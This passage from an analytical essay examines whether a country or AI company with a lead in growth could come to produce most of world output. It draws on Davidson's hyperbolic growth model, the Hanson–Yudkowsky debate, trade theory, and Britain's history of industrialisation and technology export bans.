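This curve is a hyperbola. As $t$ approaches $1/(kY_0)$, the denominator approaches zero and output goes to infinity. A larger $Y_0$ brings that date closer. Suppose two economies of sizes 60 and 40 have the same $k$, don't trade, and neither has a head start, with $k$ set so that the larger one initially grows at 5 per cent a year.

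| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 20 | infinite | 120 | 100% |

The smaller economy has only tripled when the larger one diverges. The larger economy's share rises by about 7 percentage points in the first ten years, and then by 14 points in the last two.

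How much the smaller economy grows before the leader diverges depends on how close they were at the start and how strongly size speeds up growth. Davidson's equation assumes that doubling an economy doubles its growth rate. On that equation, a smaller economy that began at 90 per cent of the leader's size would grow tenfold. Roodman estimated from history that each doubling raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. With that figure, the smaller economy in the original example grows almost 19-fold. For the larger economy in that example to become 99 times as large as the smaller one, it must grow about 200-fold on Davidson's equation and about 1,000-fold on Roodman's. The conclusion still holds under Roodman's weaker assumption, provided the leader can grow that much.

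This result is less likely to hold if economies trade, because the equation treats each economy as closed to trade. When economies trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster, so to become dominant the leader has to start with more than half of world output, either alone or together with its trading partners.

### Why no economy actually diverges

An economy can't produce an infinite amount of anything, so the hyperbola must fail at some point. The best-known failure is the projection that world population would become infinite in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made it in *Doomsday* (1960) by fitting a curve almost identical to Davidson's to 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ. They reasoned that a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive because people can communicate and cooperate, whereas fruit flies in a milk bottle only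 compete for food. The curve missed the data by about 7 per cent on average, and the date had a margin of error of five and a half years.

Von Foerster's population formula kept working for decades after it was published. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, dates the first real trouble to around 1993. For 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the true number. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula fit two thousand years of data well and made decent predictions for thirty more, but that didn't show what would end the trend.

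That brake wouldn't slow an economy run by robots, since its owners could build more workers whenever it was profitable. But an automated economy can grow only as fast as its physical capital can reproduce itself, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues. This sets a minimum doubling time, and once the economy reaches it, growth is no faster than exponential. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* similarly says that the human population could at most double each generation, even in the Garden of Eden. Better technology can shorten the economy's minimum doubling time, but not to zero. Eventually growth slows or stops, because energy and materials run short or nothing important is left to invent.

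Replacing the hyperbola with something more realistic has an odd consequence. In the example above, the smaller economy reaches size 60 in year 10, which is where the larger one started. It is following the same path ten years behind, and it stays ten years behind. Superexponential growth has turned a difference in size into a head start. If growth then settles at a constant doubling time, the final ratio between the two is

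$$2^{L/D}$$

where $L$ is the lag between them. With a two-year doubling time, a ten-year lag makes the larger economy 32 times as big.

Davidson makes a similar calculation in a footnote to the same essay. If one country's output is 50 per cent larger than another's and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger one is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader ends up 128 times as large and produces over 99 per cent of their combined output.

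The calculation that a 14-year lead makes the leader 128 times as large as the laggard is correct if growth levels off at a two-year doubling time and stays there for at least 14 years. If growth is still hyperbolic, the leader is only about six times as large when its doubling time reaches two years, because it grew more slowly for nearly all of the previous 14 years. It is 99 times as large only once its doubling time has fallen to about five weeks. Davidson's conclusion therefore needs either extremely fast growth or a long period of very fast growth.

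If growth stops altogether, the laggard catches up. It reaches the same limits $L$ years after the leader, and the relative size of their economies then depends on their land, energy and other resources. Davidson accepts this, and suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Without some step like that, the leader's dominance is temporary. It could still do a great deal if it produced nearly everything for 14 years, but much less if it did so for only ten weeks.

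### Could a leader sell its innovations and still pull ahead?

In their 2008 debate, Hanson pressed Yudkowsky to explain why one AI's innovations wouldn't soon spread to the others. A later reader of the debate pointed out that even if innovations did spread, the leader could still pull away if its rate of innovation rose more than in proportion to its size.

Suppose the number of innovations a firm makes rises with its size to the power 1.2. A firm ten times as large as a competitor then makes about 16 times as many innovations, or 58 per cent more per dollar of capital. If it licensed all of them to the competitor, both firms would have the same technology, but the larger one would have 58 per cent more licensing income per dollar of capital. If it reinvested that income, it would grow faster, and its advantage would increase as it grew. With a power of 2, and with all growth coming from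 reinvested licensing income, this becomes Davidson's equation.

The reader who suggested this thought that the experience of ordinary firms counted against it and that the analogy with brains was less clear. Whether it works also depends on whether the leader's rivals pool what they learn. A large firm may out-innovate a hundred separate small ones of the same total size, if only because the small ones duplicate work. But if an AI company has 1 per cent of the world's research capacity and the other 99 per cent share their results freely, the others count as one very large researcher. With the power at 1.2, they would make about 2.5 times as many innovations per dollar as the company does. A disproportionate return to size helps whichever side is bigger, and that would usually be the rivals. It would help the company only if its rivals were divided or if it had something they couldn't copy.

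### How small can the starter be?

Christiano estimated for Grace's reading group that a billion-dollar team would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to become dominant. That would bring its output to $10 trillion a year, a tenth of what the world now produces. A participant objected that this was too strict, because controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces, might be enough. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

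The team would need about a 100,000-fold rise in productivity to match the rest of the world today. That is between 16 and 17 doublings, which would take 33 weeks at the two-week pace or nearly 17 years at the yearly one. Rivals would have all that time to respond, so a rise that would be decisive overnight might not be if it took eight months.

Christiano also described a way for a company's share of output to jump without the company growing. Output shares depend on prices, and prices can change quickly. If AI research capacity suddenly turned out to be worth more than nearly everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent. The value of what it owned would have to rise about 90,000-fold relative to everything else. Christiano thought this fairly unlikely, and thought clearer communication could make it even less likely. It would require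 almost everyone to be surprised, because investors who saw the change coming would bid up the price of AI companies beforehand and other firms would buy research capacity of their own.

Davidson's calculation for a single company, in an appendix to the 2025 essay, uses capital instead of output. It assumes the company has a monopoly on frontier AI, and so controls nearly all the world's cognitive labour once AI does most of it. The company still needs machines and factories. It can't buy enough of them, because the world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, four times annual output, and even spending $1 trillion a year would make little difference. So the company has to build capital that builds more capital, and overtake the rest of the world before somebody else develops comparable AI.

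Davidson supposes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to

$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512\text{ trillion}$$

which is more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. With a two-week doubling time the company would get there in about 17 weeks. But Davidson expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, and bet against the company. At that rate it would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half of one per cent of the world's capital, and it would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight years.

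A commenter on the essay asked why we should start counting from AGI. Davidson's original reasoning was about learning from production. If the rest of the world still has more capital when it gets the same AI, it will build more in its next doubling than the company has ever built. It will also learn more, so its technology will become better than the company's, and the company can't catch up after that.

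Davidson later decided that the clock should start later, when the "software intelligence explosion" ends. During this period AI rapidly improves AI software, and rivals can catch up only after it ends. By then the company would have much more capable AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. Much smarter AI might also learn more from each machine it built, and the company could apply the lessons of one doubling to the next, whereas the rest of the world would do all its building at once. In a note added to the essay, Davidson wrote that the company's chances were better than the original calculation implied.

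In the comments, Davidson gave new numbers for the most plausible version: a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double every month at first and faster later. The acceleration is essential because, with a constant one-month doubling time, $250 billion becomes only $16 trillion in six months, which is 4 per cent of what everyone else has. Drawing level takes between 10 and 11 doublings, which fit into six months only if growth becomes twice as fast roughly every six doublings. The commenter had supposed that growth becomes twice as fast every three doublings, in which case the company would draw level in about four months.

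Davidson still thinks the economics are probably against the company, though less confidently than before. One reason to doubt the company would succeed is that Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that industry will speed up later and more slowly than AI software. Robots that double in number in days or weeks would come at the end, when rivals may already have the software. On the other hand, the $400 trillion figure overstates the capital the company would have to compete with, because the rest of the world wouldn't devote all of it to growth.

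Elsewhere in the comments, an *AI 2027* co-author suggested that even Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Israel produces about 0.5 per cent of world output. To reach half of world output in six months, its economy would have to double every three and a half weeks from the first day. Davidson replied that it was hard to know whether physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software explosion. If Israel's economy doubled every three months, it would have 2 per cent of world output after six months.

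## Would a fast-growing entity need to trade?

An entity that doubled its output every two weeks would probably need trade to get started, but would hardly need it a few months later. Its first factories and chips would contain materials and parts from all over the world. But suppliers whose output doubles every 15 years couldn't keep up with its orders for long, so it would soon have to make nearly everything itself or help its suppliers grow as fast as it did.

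### Comparative advantage

Economists have a standard reason to expect even a vastly superior economy to trade. Suppose the leader can make 1,000 machines a week, mine 1,000 tonnes of copper, or do any mixture of the two, while everyone else combined can make 10 machines or mine 100 tonnes. The leader can produce far more of either, but it gives up one machine for each tonne of copper it mines, while the outsiders give up only a tenth of a machine. Because the outsiders give up less to produce copper, they have a comparative advantage in it.

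Now let the outsiders stop making machines, mine 100 tonnes, and sell 50 of them to the leader for half a machine each.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 800 machines, 200 tonnes | 825 machines, 200 tonnes |
| Everyone else | 5 machines, 50 tonnes | 25 machines, 50 tonnes |

The leader has to mine only 150 tonnes, so it can make 850 machines and keep 825 after trading 25 for the copper. The outsiders end up with five times as many machines as before.

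The leader gains about 3 per cent from trading, but that percentage shrinks as the leader grows. If its output doubles every two weeks, it could make 32 times as much after ten weeks. Another 50 tonnes of copper would still save it 25 machines, but that would be only 0.1 per cent of the machines it makes.

Any price between a tenth of a machine and a whole machine per tonne leaves both sides better off. If many companies in the leader's economy want copper, they will bid the price up to nearly one machine, because mining a tonne themselves would cost them a whole machine. The outsiders then get almost all the gain. If the leader buys as a single customer and the outsiders have nobody else to sell to, it can get away with paying just over a tenth of a machine.

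Davidson's Forethought essay describes a more realistic case, in which the country that leads in AI would have abundant cognitive labour but most of the world's factories and manual workers would be elsewhere. For example, American AI systems might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices for this advice and keep most of the gain. If several companies competed, most of the gain might go to the factory owners instead.

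### What the example leaves out

Somebody has to negotiate the purchase and inspect, ship and insure the copper. A tonne bought from outsiders saves at most nine-tenths of a machine, so if these transaction costs exceed that, no price makes the trade worthwhile. Waiting for people to reply might add a lot to the costs for an AI that works much faster than they do. A comment in *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of Autarky*, an online discussion of Hanson's essay, argues that such an AI would find it easier to copy itself than to get humans up to speed. The copies could then depend heavily on one another while people had no role in their economy.

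Fast growth makes shipping delays expensive. Suppose a cargo takes four weeks to arrive and the leader pays in advance. If the leader's economy doubles every two weeks, it could have quadrupled that money by investing it at home, so importing is worthwhile only if the goods cost less than a quarter as much as making them at home. If the economy doubles every year, the same wait adds only about 5 per cent to the cost. The leader could avoid most of the cost of delay by paying on delivery, since waiting four weeks costs a slow-growing supplier very little. With a two-week doubling time, though, it would still have to order for an economy four times its present size, because that is how large it would be when the cargo arrived.

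The example also assumes that the leader pays for what it wants. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that a project able to steal faster than the world economy grows could eventually dominate it without doing much honest work. Christiano answered that the project would have to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that AI looks more suited to production than to war. He thought it much more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. Fast growth also gives the leader less reason to steal anything it can build. Once the leader is as large as the rest of the world, seizing every factory elsewhere would double its size, but it could double on its own in two weeks.

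Growth can't produce more land, ores or sunlight. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that area, averaging 10 watts per square metre, would supply 20 kilowatts, enough for 40 robots that draw half a kilowatt each. The land that feeds a worker could therefore be worth far more to the leader than the worker's labour. Comparative advantage implies that the worker can still produce something worth selling, but the wage might not cover the rent on the land that grows the worker's food. Outsiders who own land could become rich by leasing it to the leader, provided the leader can't seize it.

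Finally, a leader can't outgrow the world while depending on it for bulk materials, because slow-growing suppliers eventually can't meet its demand. Suppose the leader starts by buying 1 per cent of the world's copper and needs copper in proportion to its output. If its output doubled every two weeks, it would need the entire world supply after 13 weeks. It would then have to open its own mines, learn to use less copper, or give its suppliers the technology to grow as fast as it does. If it shared that technology with most of its suppliers, their share of world output would stop shrinking, and the leader might never produce most of the total.

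### How much do economies gain from trade?

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, derive a simple formula for the share of real income that a country would lose by moving to autarky:

$$1 - \lambda^{1/\theta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of its spending on home-produced goods, and $\theta$ is the trade elasticity. An elasticity of 5 means that if trade costs rise by 1 per cent, spending on imports falls by about 5 per cent relative to spending on home goods. The higher the elasticity, the more easily people can replace imports with home goods, and the less they lose by going without imports.

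The simplest model behind the formula has each country making its own distinct good. When trade becomes slightly more costly, people shift some of their spending to home goods, so $\lambda$ rises. A 1 per cent rise in $\lambda$ corresponds to a $1/\theta$ per cent fall in real income, where $\theta$ measures how readily people switch. Adding up these small losses until $\lambda$ reaches 1, where people buy nothing from abroad, gives the formula. Arkolakis and colleagues showed that several newer and more detailed trade models give the same answer.

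The table uses an elasticity of 5 and adds the time the economy would need to grow back to its original size.

| Share spent on home goods | Loss from autarky | Recovery time if output doubles every two weeks | Recovery time if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 2.8 days | 10 weeks |
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 10 hours | 11 days |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 1 hour | 1 day |

Arkolakis and colleagues estimated the United States' gains from trade in 2000, when imports made up 7 per cent of spending, at 0.7 per cent of income with an elasticity of 10 and 1.4 per cent with an elasticity of 5. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013), in *Trade Theory with Numbers*, estimated 1.8 per cent from 2008 data. Smaller countries depend more on trade, and the same calculation gave 8 per cent for Ireland and Hungary.

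A leader could lose much more by giving up trade than these figures imply, because the formula treats everything a country buys as one category in which home goods can replace imports fairly easily. That assumption fails for an input with no substitute. Suppose a country spends 0.1 per cent of its income on imported chipmaking machines. With an elasticity of 5, the formula gives a loss of 0.02 per cent of income from doing without them. But if the country can't make chips any other way, it loses its whole chip industry and everything that depends on new chips.

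The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. If 90 per cent of spending goes on home goods and the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 5, the loss is 65 per cent instead of 2.1. When Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare divided the economy into 35 industries, the average gain over the countries they studied rose from 4.4 to 15.3 per cent. One reason is that their many-industry model treats every industry's product as essential, so if a country could not make one of them, its calculated loss would be total. When they also let industries buy inputs from one another, the average rose to about 27 per cent, and the figure for the United States doubled to about 8. In versions where firms also needed those inputs to launch new products, the real data on who buys from whom implied infinite gains for every country, so they had to use averaged data. The models are least reliable for the kind of loss that a leader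 would have to worry about.

### Losing output or losing growth

As an illustration, Davidson supposes that if the United States abruptly stopped trading after AGI, output in every country might fall to a third of its previous level. This is far more pessimistic than the simple formula, which gives a loss that large only for an economy that buys 99.6 per cent of its goods abroad. Even so, an economy that doubles every two weeks would recover in about three weeks. Recovery would take 19 months at a one-year doubling time, and 24 years at today's growth rate.

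A lower growth rate does less damage than the threefold fall at first, but the damage keeps increasing. If autarky lengthened the doubling time from 2 weeks to 2.2, the economy would double fewer than 24 times in a year instead of 26, and would end the year at about a fifth of the size it would otherwise have reached. In this example, the loss from slower growth would exceed the loss from the threefold fall after about 35 weeks.

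Neither setback would necessarily stop the leader. A company with 0.01 per cent of world output needs a head start of 27 weeks to match the rest of the world, and either setback would add about three weeks. A country with a quarter of world output needs just over three weeks. Slower growth would add only two days, but a threefold fall in its output would double the head start it needs if other countries' output didn't fall too.

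These calculations assume that the economy keeps doubling at the same pace after its output falls. With superexponential growth it wouldn't, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. In Davidson's equation, where the growth rate is proportional to output, cutting output to a third triples the time left before output diverges. An economy 20 years from that point would then be 60 years from it. If the next doubling would have taken two weeks, the same cut would extend the remaining time from 4 weeks to 12. A leader that expects its growth to accelerate therefore has a strong reason to keep trading until late in the process.

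### Rebuilding a chip industry

Some losses from giving up trade would take a fixed time to repair, however fast the rest of the economy grew. Chips are the clearest example. Nvidia designs chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them using machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands with German optics. Davidson asks readers to imagine that the United States had to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could produce more chips.

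If that took six months, and the leader could not grow in the meantime, the leader would need a head start six months longer. A country with a quarter of world output would then need about 29 weeks instead of three. Stockpiles would help less the faster the economy grew. A year's supply of chips at the current rate of use would last about nine months if use doubled every year, but only eight and a half weeks if use doubled every two weeks.

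Even an uninterrupted supply of chips from today's industry couldn't support an economy that doubled every two weeks. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so for chip output to double every two weeks, the factory would have to be starting about 90 times as many chips as it was finishing. An economy that grew that fast would need much faster production methods and the ability to copy almost its entire supply chain, including chip factories, every two weeks. By then a chip embargo would do it little harm. An embargo could do far more harm earlier, while the economy still depended on foreign factories.

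### Are these dreams of autarky?

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson argues that futurists tend to exaggerate how self-sufficient future technologies and societies will be. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and until a few centuries ago so did a small tribe. Hanson suspects that futurists unconsciously picture their future political unit as such a tribe. Modern factories, however, use parts made far away, from materials found in still other places. The transport pays for itself many times over because specialists who work near one another are much better at improving what they do.

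Futurists could have this bias and still be right about a particular technology, so Hanson's economic points matter more. One is that nanotechnology, by giving control over individual atoms, would directly cheapen only the physical capital used in manufacturing. That capital accounted for about 5 per cent of output when Hanson wrote, and manufacturing as a whole for about 15 per cent. Hanson also thought that a machine that could make anything would need AI far more advanced than any that existed, because it would have to handle quality control, waste and its own errors. The argument that one actor could outgrow the world already assumes such AI, so this point shows only that the argument depends on that assumption.

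Hanson's other main point is that being part of a larger economy helps growth. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. In the past, when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. To take over, a small group would need an area of technology in which progress depended only on its own advances and was enough by itself to overtake everyone else. Hanson wrote that "the world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description."

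AI may still need to trade, since AI research depends on chips and electricity that other industries supply. Andersson Lipcsey (2023), in *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, reports that the industries most tied into international supply chains also have the largest shares of AI patents, trademarks and publications. This correlation describes the current AI industry and gives little evidence about what an advanced AI could do with its own factories.

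In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart published the idea openly and never suggested that his team could take over the world. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. But Engelbart's tools couldn't do research by themselves, and a leader with millions of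 AI researchers might have a large enough community of its own.

Yudkowsky argues that the need to trade depends on whether an entity has its own supply chain. Someone who received a modern computer in 1950 couldn't use it to take over the world, because they would have no chip factories to make more. A nanofactory able to copy itself would include its own supply chain, so its owner could fail only by designing new things too slowly. Yudkowsky added that automating one step of production helps little while people still do the others, so the big gain comes when no step needs people.

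Hanson replied that automated production needn't be local. Each group could automate the part it was best at and ship the results to the others. Yudkowsky offered computing as a counterexample, because sending data is extremely cheap and yet people did most of their calculations on the general-purpose processor in front of them. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the example now supports Hanson, since people send their hardest computing tasks to distant data centres full of specialised AI chips. Hanson seems to be right that automation by itself wouldn't concentrate production in one place. A two-week doubling time might, because it would leave so little time for shipping.

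Hanson accepts that self-sufficiency is physically possible, but he claims that small isolated groups will stay less capable than small groups that trade, even as both improve. This is a strong argument against a leader cutting itself off while it is still small. The argument is much weaker once the leader is larger than everyone else combined, because the leader would then have more specialists, factories and researchers of its own than it could reach by trading.

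### Sell the technology or keep it?

Small groups with a new technology seldom hoard it. In his guest section for Grace's reading group, Christiano argues that this is because a technology is more useful the more widely people can deploy it, so its inventors usually do best by selling or leasing it to everyone. War can be an exception, because customers may be enemies. Even then, he expects groups to share technology with allies until at most a handful of factions remain.

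Grace doubts that a successful AI project would need to think hard about whether to sell or hoard, because one option would obviously be better in the circumstances. The inventor of writing, for example, might have thought it a good way to seize power alone, but would have been wrong to keep it secret.

A company's growth rate helps to show whether it would do better by selling or by growing alone. Suppose a company produces $10 billion a year and could earn $1 trillion a year by licensing its technology to the rest of the world. That is 1 per cent of world output and 100 times the company's own. To reach the same income by growing alone, the company would need to double its output between six and seven times, which would take 13 weeks if output doubled every two weeks and nearly seven years if it doubled every year. With yearly doublings, selling is clearly better unless the company cares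 more about dominance than about money. With two-week doublings, the company might outgrow the income from the licences before it finished negotiating them.

The company could also sell some things and keep others. Hanson's UberTool, for example, sells minor patents while keeping its main improvements to itself. A real company might sell ordinary AI services but not the robots that build robots.

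### Trading blocs and the 50 per cent threshold

Davidson agrees that trade matters. In his model of superexponential growth, a leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with its trading partners. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and refused to trade, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. If it had 51 per cent, its economy would be larger than all the others combined.

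Davidson thinks a country might reach half of world output through its lead in AI. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. China might reach half instead, especially if superintelligence requires a huge industrial build-out. A bloc of the United States and its allies would already meet the threshold.

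The threshold assumes that everybody gets the new technology at the same time. A long enough head start can make up for small size, as it does for the 0.01 per cent company. The threshold also assumes that the outsiders all trade with one another. If a country had 25 per cent of world output and the outsiders split into four equal blocs, each bloc would have less than 19 per cent and be smaller than the country.

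Trade in goods also probably doesn't link economies as completely as Davidson's model assumes. If the United States gains only 2 to 8 per cent of its income from trade, as the estimates above suggest, then trade in goods can't be the main reason countries grow at similar rates. Shared ideas probably matter more. A country that stopped buying foreign goods but kept learning from foreign research might do much better than the threshold implies.

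### Decoupling gradually

Davidson finds it especially plausible that a leader would phase out trade gradually, so that its output would keep growing, only more slowly than with full trade. He thinks a country already growing at unprecedented speed might accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting economic dominance.

Fast growth alone would partly decouple the leader from other economies. If the leader kept buying the same amount from abroad, imports as a share of its output would halve with each doubling. Imports worth 10 per cent of output would fall below 0.1 per cent after seven doublings, or 14 weeks. The leader would need a deliberate effort only to replace inputs it couldn't yet produce, such as advanced chips.

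A large economy can also restrict trade severely and lose little income, at least in conventional models. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare calculate that a 20 per cent American tariff on all imports would raise American real income by about 0.3 per cent if nobody retaliated, because foreign sellers would have to accept lower prices. If every country imposed a 40 per cent tariff, the United States would lose 0.8 per cent, less than any other country, while the average country would lose 2.3 per cent. These results assume that domestic goods can replace imports, so they apply better to cars and clothes than to chip-making machines.

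### Who can afford to walk away?

A leader that could manage without trade might never have to give it up. Davidson points out that it could threaten to stop trading to get a better deal. It might accept only trades that left it able to outgrow everyone else, and so avoid the temporary loss of output that stopping trade would cause. Outsiders might agree to this because refusing would make them poorer and the leader would outgrow them anyway.

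Differences in growth rates would make the threat stronger. Suppose a breakdown in trade cut output threefold on both sides. The leader, doubling its output every two weeks, would recover in three weeks, while the outsiders would need 24 years at their slower rate. Both sides would know this when they negotiated.

Early on, though, a few suppliers could have more bargaining power than the leader. Suppose only one company can make a machine the leader needs, and the leader would take six months to develop its own. If the leader's output could double every two weeks with the machine, a six-month delay would mean forgoing 13 doublings, or about an 8,000-fold increase. The leader would pay almost anything to avoid the wait. Once the leader had built its own version, the supplier could charge no more than that version cost to make. A supplier that wanted a share of the leader's growth would have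 to negotiate for it before then.

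## Who pulled ahead in earlier growth transitions, and for how long?

Britain was the first country to industrialise, but it never produced more than about 9 per cent of world output. It reached that share around 1870, when China's economy was still nearly twice as large, and the United States overtook Britain a couple of years later. Groups larger than a single country did better. Early farmers replaced much of Europe's foraging population, though this took thousands of years. By 1913, Western Europe and its main former settler colonies together produced more than half of world output.

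### How farming spread

Farming reached Greece nearly 9,000 years ago and Britain about 6,000 years ago, so it crossed Europe at roughly a kilometre a year. By Hanson's estimate, the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, or about three times during the crossing. If population grew in step with output, as it mostly did then, the first farmers could have become eight times as numerous as a group that was originally the same size but started farming last.

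It is less clear how many foragers took up farming themselves. Hanson (2008), in *History of Transition Inequality*, estimated that invading farmers contributed 20 to 50 per cent of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, and that the rest came from locals who learned to farm. Ancient DNA, most of it sequenced since then, suggests more replacement in Europe. The first farmers in Germany and Britain got most of their ancestry from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and a small part from local foragers. So foragers there probably copied farming less successfully than Hanson thought.

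Farmers from the Near East had a head start but didn't take over the world, partly because people in China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea began farming independently. A head start can end because somebody else invents the same thing, even if nobody copies it. Farming also spread village by village, and no organisation could have decided to keep seeds and animals from everyone else.

### Britain's share of the world economy

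Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1-2001 AD* (2003) gives the most widely used estimates of historical output, adjusted for price differences between countries. The early figures are rough. The table shows percentages of world output.

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
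| Germany | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| United States | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| China | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| Japan | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Western Europe, United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 18 | 22 | 25 | 43 | 54 | 57 | 51 | 45 |

Between 1820 and 1870 British output grew by 2 per cent a year, while output in the rest of the world grew by 0.9 per cent. If both had kept growing at those rates, Britain would have reached half of world output in about 2067. Its lead ended long before that. Counting from 1820, British output had doubled about one and a half times when the United States drew level in the early 1870s, two and a half times when Germany did in about 1907, and nearly four times when Japan did in the early 1960s. (These dates assume steady growth between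 the years in the table. Counting from 1700 would add nearly two doublings to each figure.)

The United States overtook Britain so early partly because its population was growing very fast. It took the lead in income per head only around 1900, according to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development*. Broadberry also finds that British income per head grew by just 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870. Britain stood out because its economy seldom shrank. This slow, steady growth is very different from the sudden acceleration that the outgrowing argument assumes.

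Manufacturing was more concentrated, but Britain never produced a quarter of the world's output even in this sector, which it had transformed. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, a textbook table with figures matching those of the economic historian Paul Bairoch shows Britain's share of world manufacturing rising from 1.9 per cent in 1750 to 22.9 per cent in 1880. By 1900 it had fallen to 18.5 per cent, and the United States had 23.6 per cent. Between 1750 and 1900, China's share fell from 33 to 6 per cent and South Asia's from about 25 to under 2 per cent.

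These figures leave out the empire. In 1870 Britain ruled India, whose economy was about a third larger than Britain's, and the two together produced 21 per cent of world output. But Britain acquired India by conquest, so their combined share isn't an example of one country outgrowing the others.

### Did Britain's share rise eightfold?

Davidson gets his figure of about 70 per cent for the United States by assuming a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution, which the Forethought essay puts at eightfold. He presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since multiplying the present American share of 25 per cent would give 200 per cent. The ratio is now 1 to 3, so an eightfold rise makes it 8 to 3, which is a share of 73 per cent.

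The arithmetic is correct, but the eightfold rise in Britain's share is measured from 1500, more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. A later starting date gives a much smaller rise.

| Starting year | Rise by 1870 in the ratio of British output to the rest of the world's | US share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8.6-fold | 74% |
| 1700 | 3.3-fold | 53% |
| 1820 | 1.8-fold | 37% |

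If the calculation starts in 1700, which seems the fairest of these dates, the United States would end up with just over the 50 per cent that Davidson thinks a leader needs. The same calculation using Britain's share of manufacturing from 1750 to 1880, instead of its share of total output, puts the United States at 84 per cent. Manufacturing would be the better comparison if AI and robots transformed nearly the whole economy, because steam and machinery at first transformed only part of it.

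About half of the rise in Britain's share of world output between 1700 and 1870 came from its population growing faster than the world's. Its share of world population went from 1.4 to 2.5 per cent, while its income per head rose from 2 to 3.6 times the world average. A country that could build its own workers might add them far faster. Britain's experience therefore gives little idea of how much such a country's share would rise, and I would not put much weight on the 70 or 53 per cent figures.

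### Britain's attempt to keep its technology at home

Britain tried for more than a century to stop its technology from spreading. One reason was John Holker, who was born near Manchester and spent several decades helping the French government obtain English tools and recruit English workers. Parliament responded with a series of laws, as ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* recounts. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (1973), the historian David Jeremy counts ten major ones between 1695 and 1799, covering textiles, metals, clocks, glass, pottery, mining and other trades. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who enticed a textile worker to emigrate faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. The export ban also applied to parts, models and plans, according to a notice in The Gazette, and anyone who sued an offender could keep half of what the offender forfeited.

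People got around the laws. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had rewarded an immigrant for his work on textile machinery, and he later built a cotton mill in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in Britain in 1810–11. French manufacturers sent agents to English workshops, probably at meal times or closing time, to offer the workers higher wages. One member of Parliament, quoted in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, complained that either the machines or the artisans were smuggled out of the country.

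Smuggled machines were of limited use without someone who understood them. In 1783 a spinning mule, a machine for making fine yarn, reached Philadelphia, but Joseph Hague couldn't assemble it, even though he had built the city's first known spinning jenny. Forty years later, the London engineer Henry Maudslay thought the French could copy the new textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias, but manufacturers in Manchester and Glasgow thought a copyist needed a full-sized machine, not just a model. Jeremy suggests that Maudslay overestimated foreign workshops because he was used to his own precision tools.

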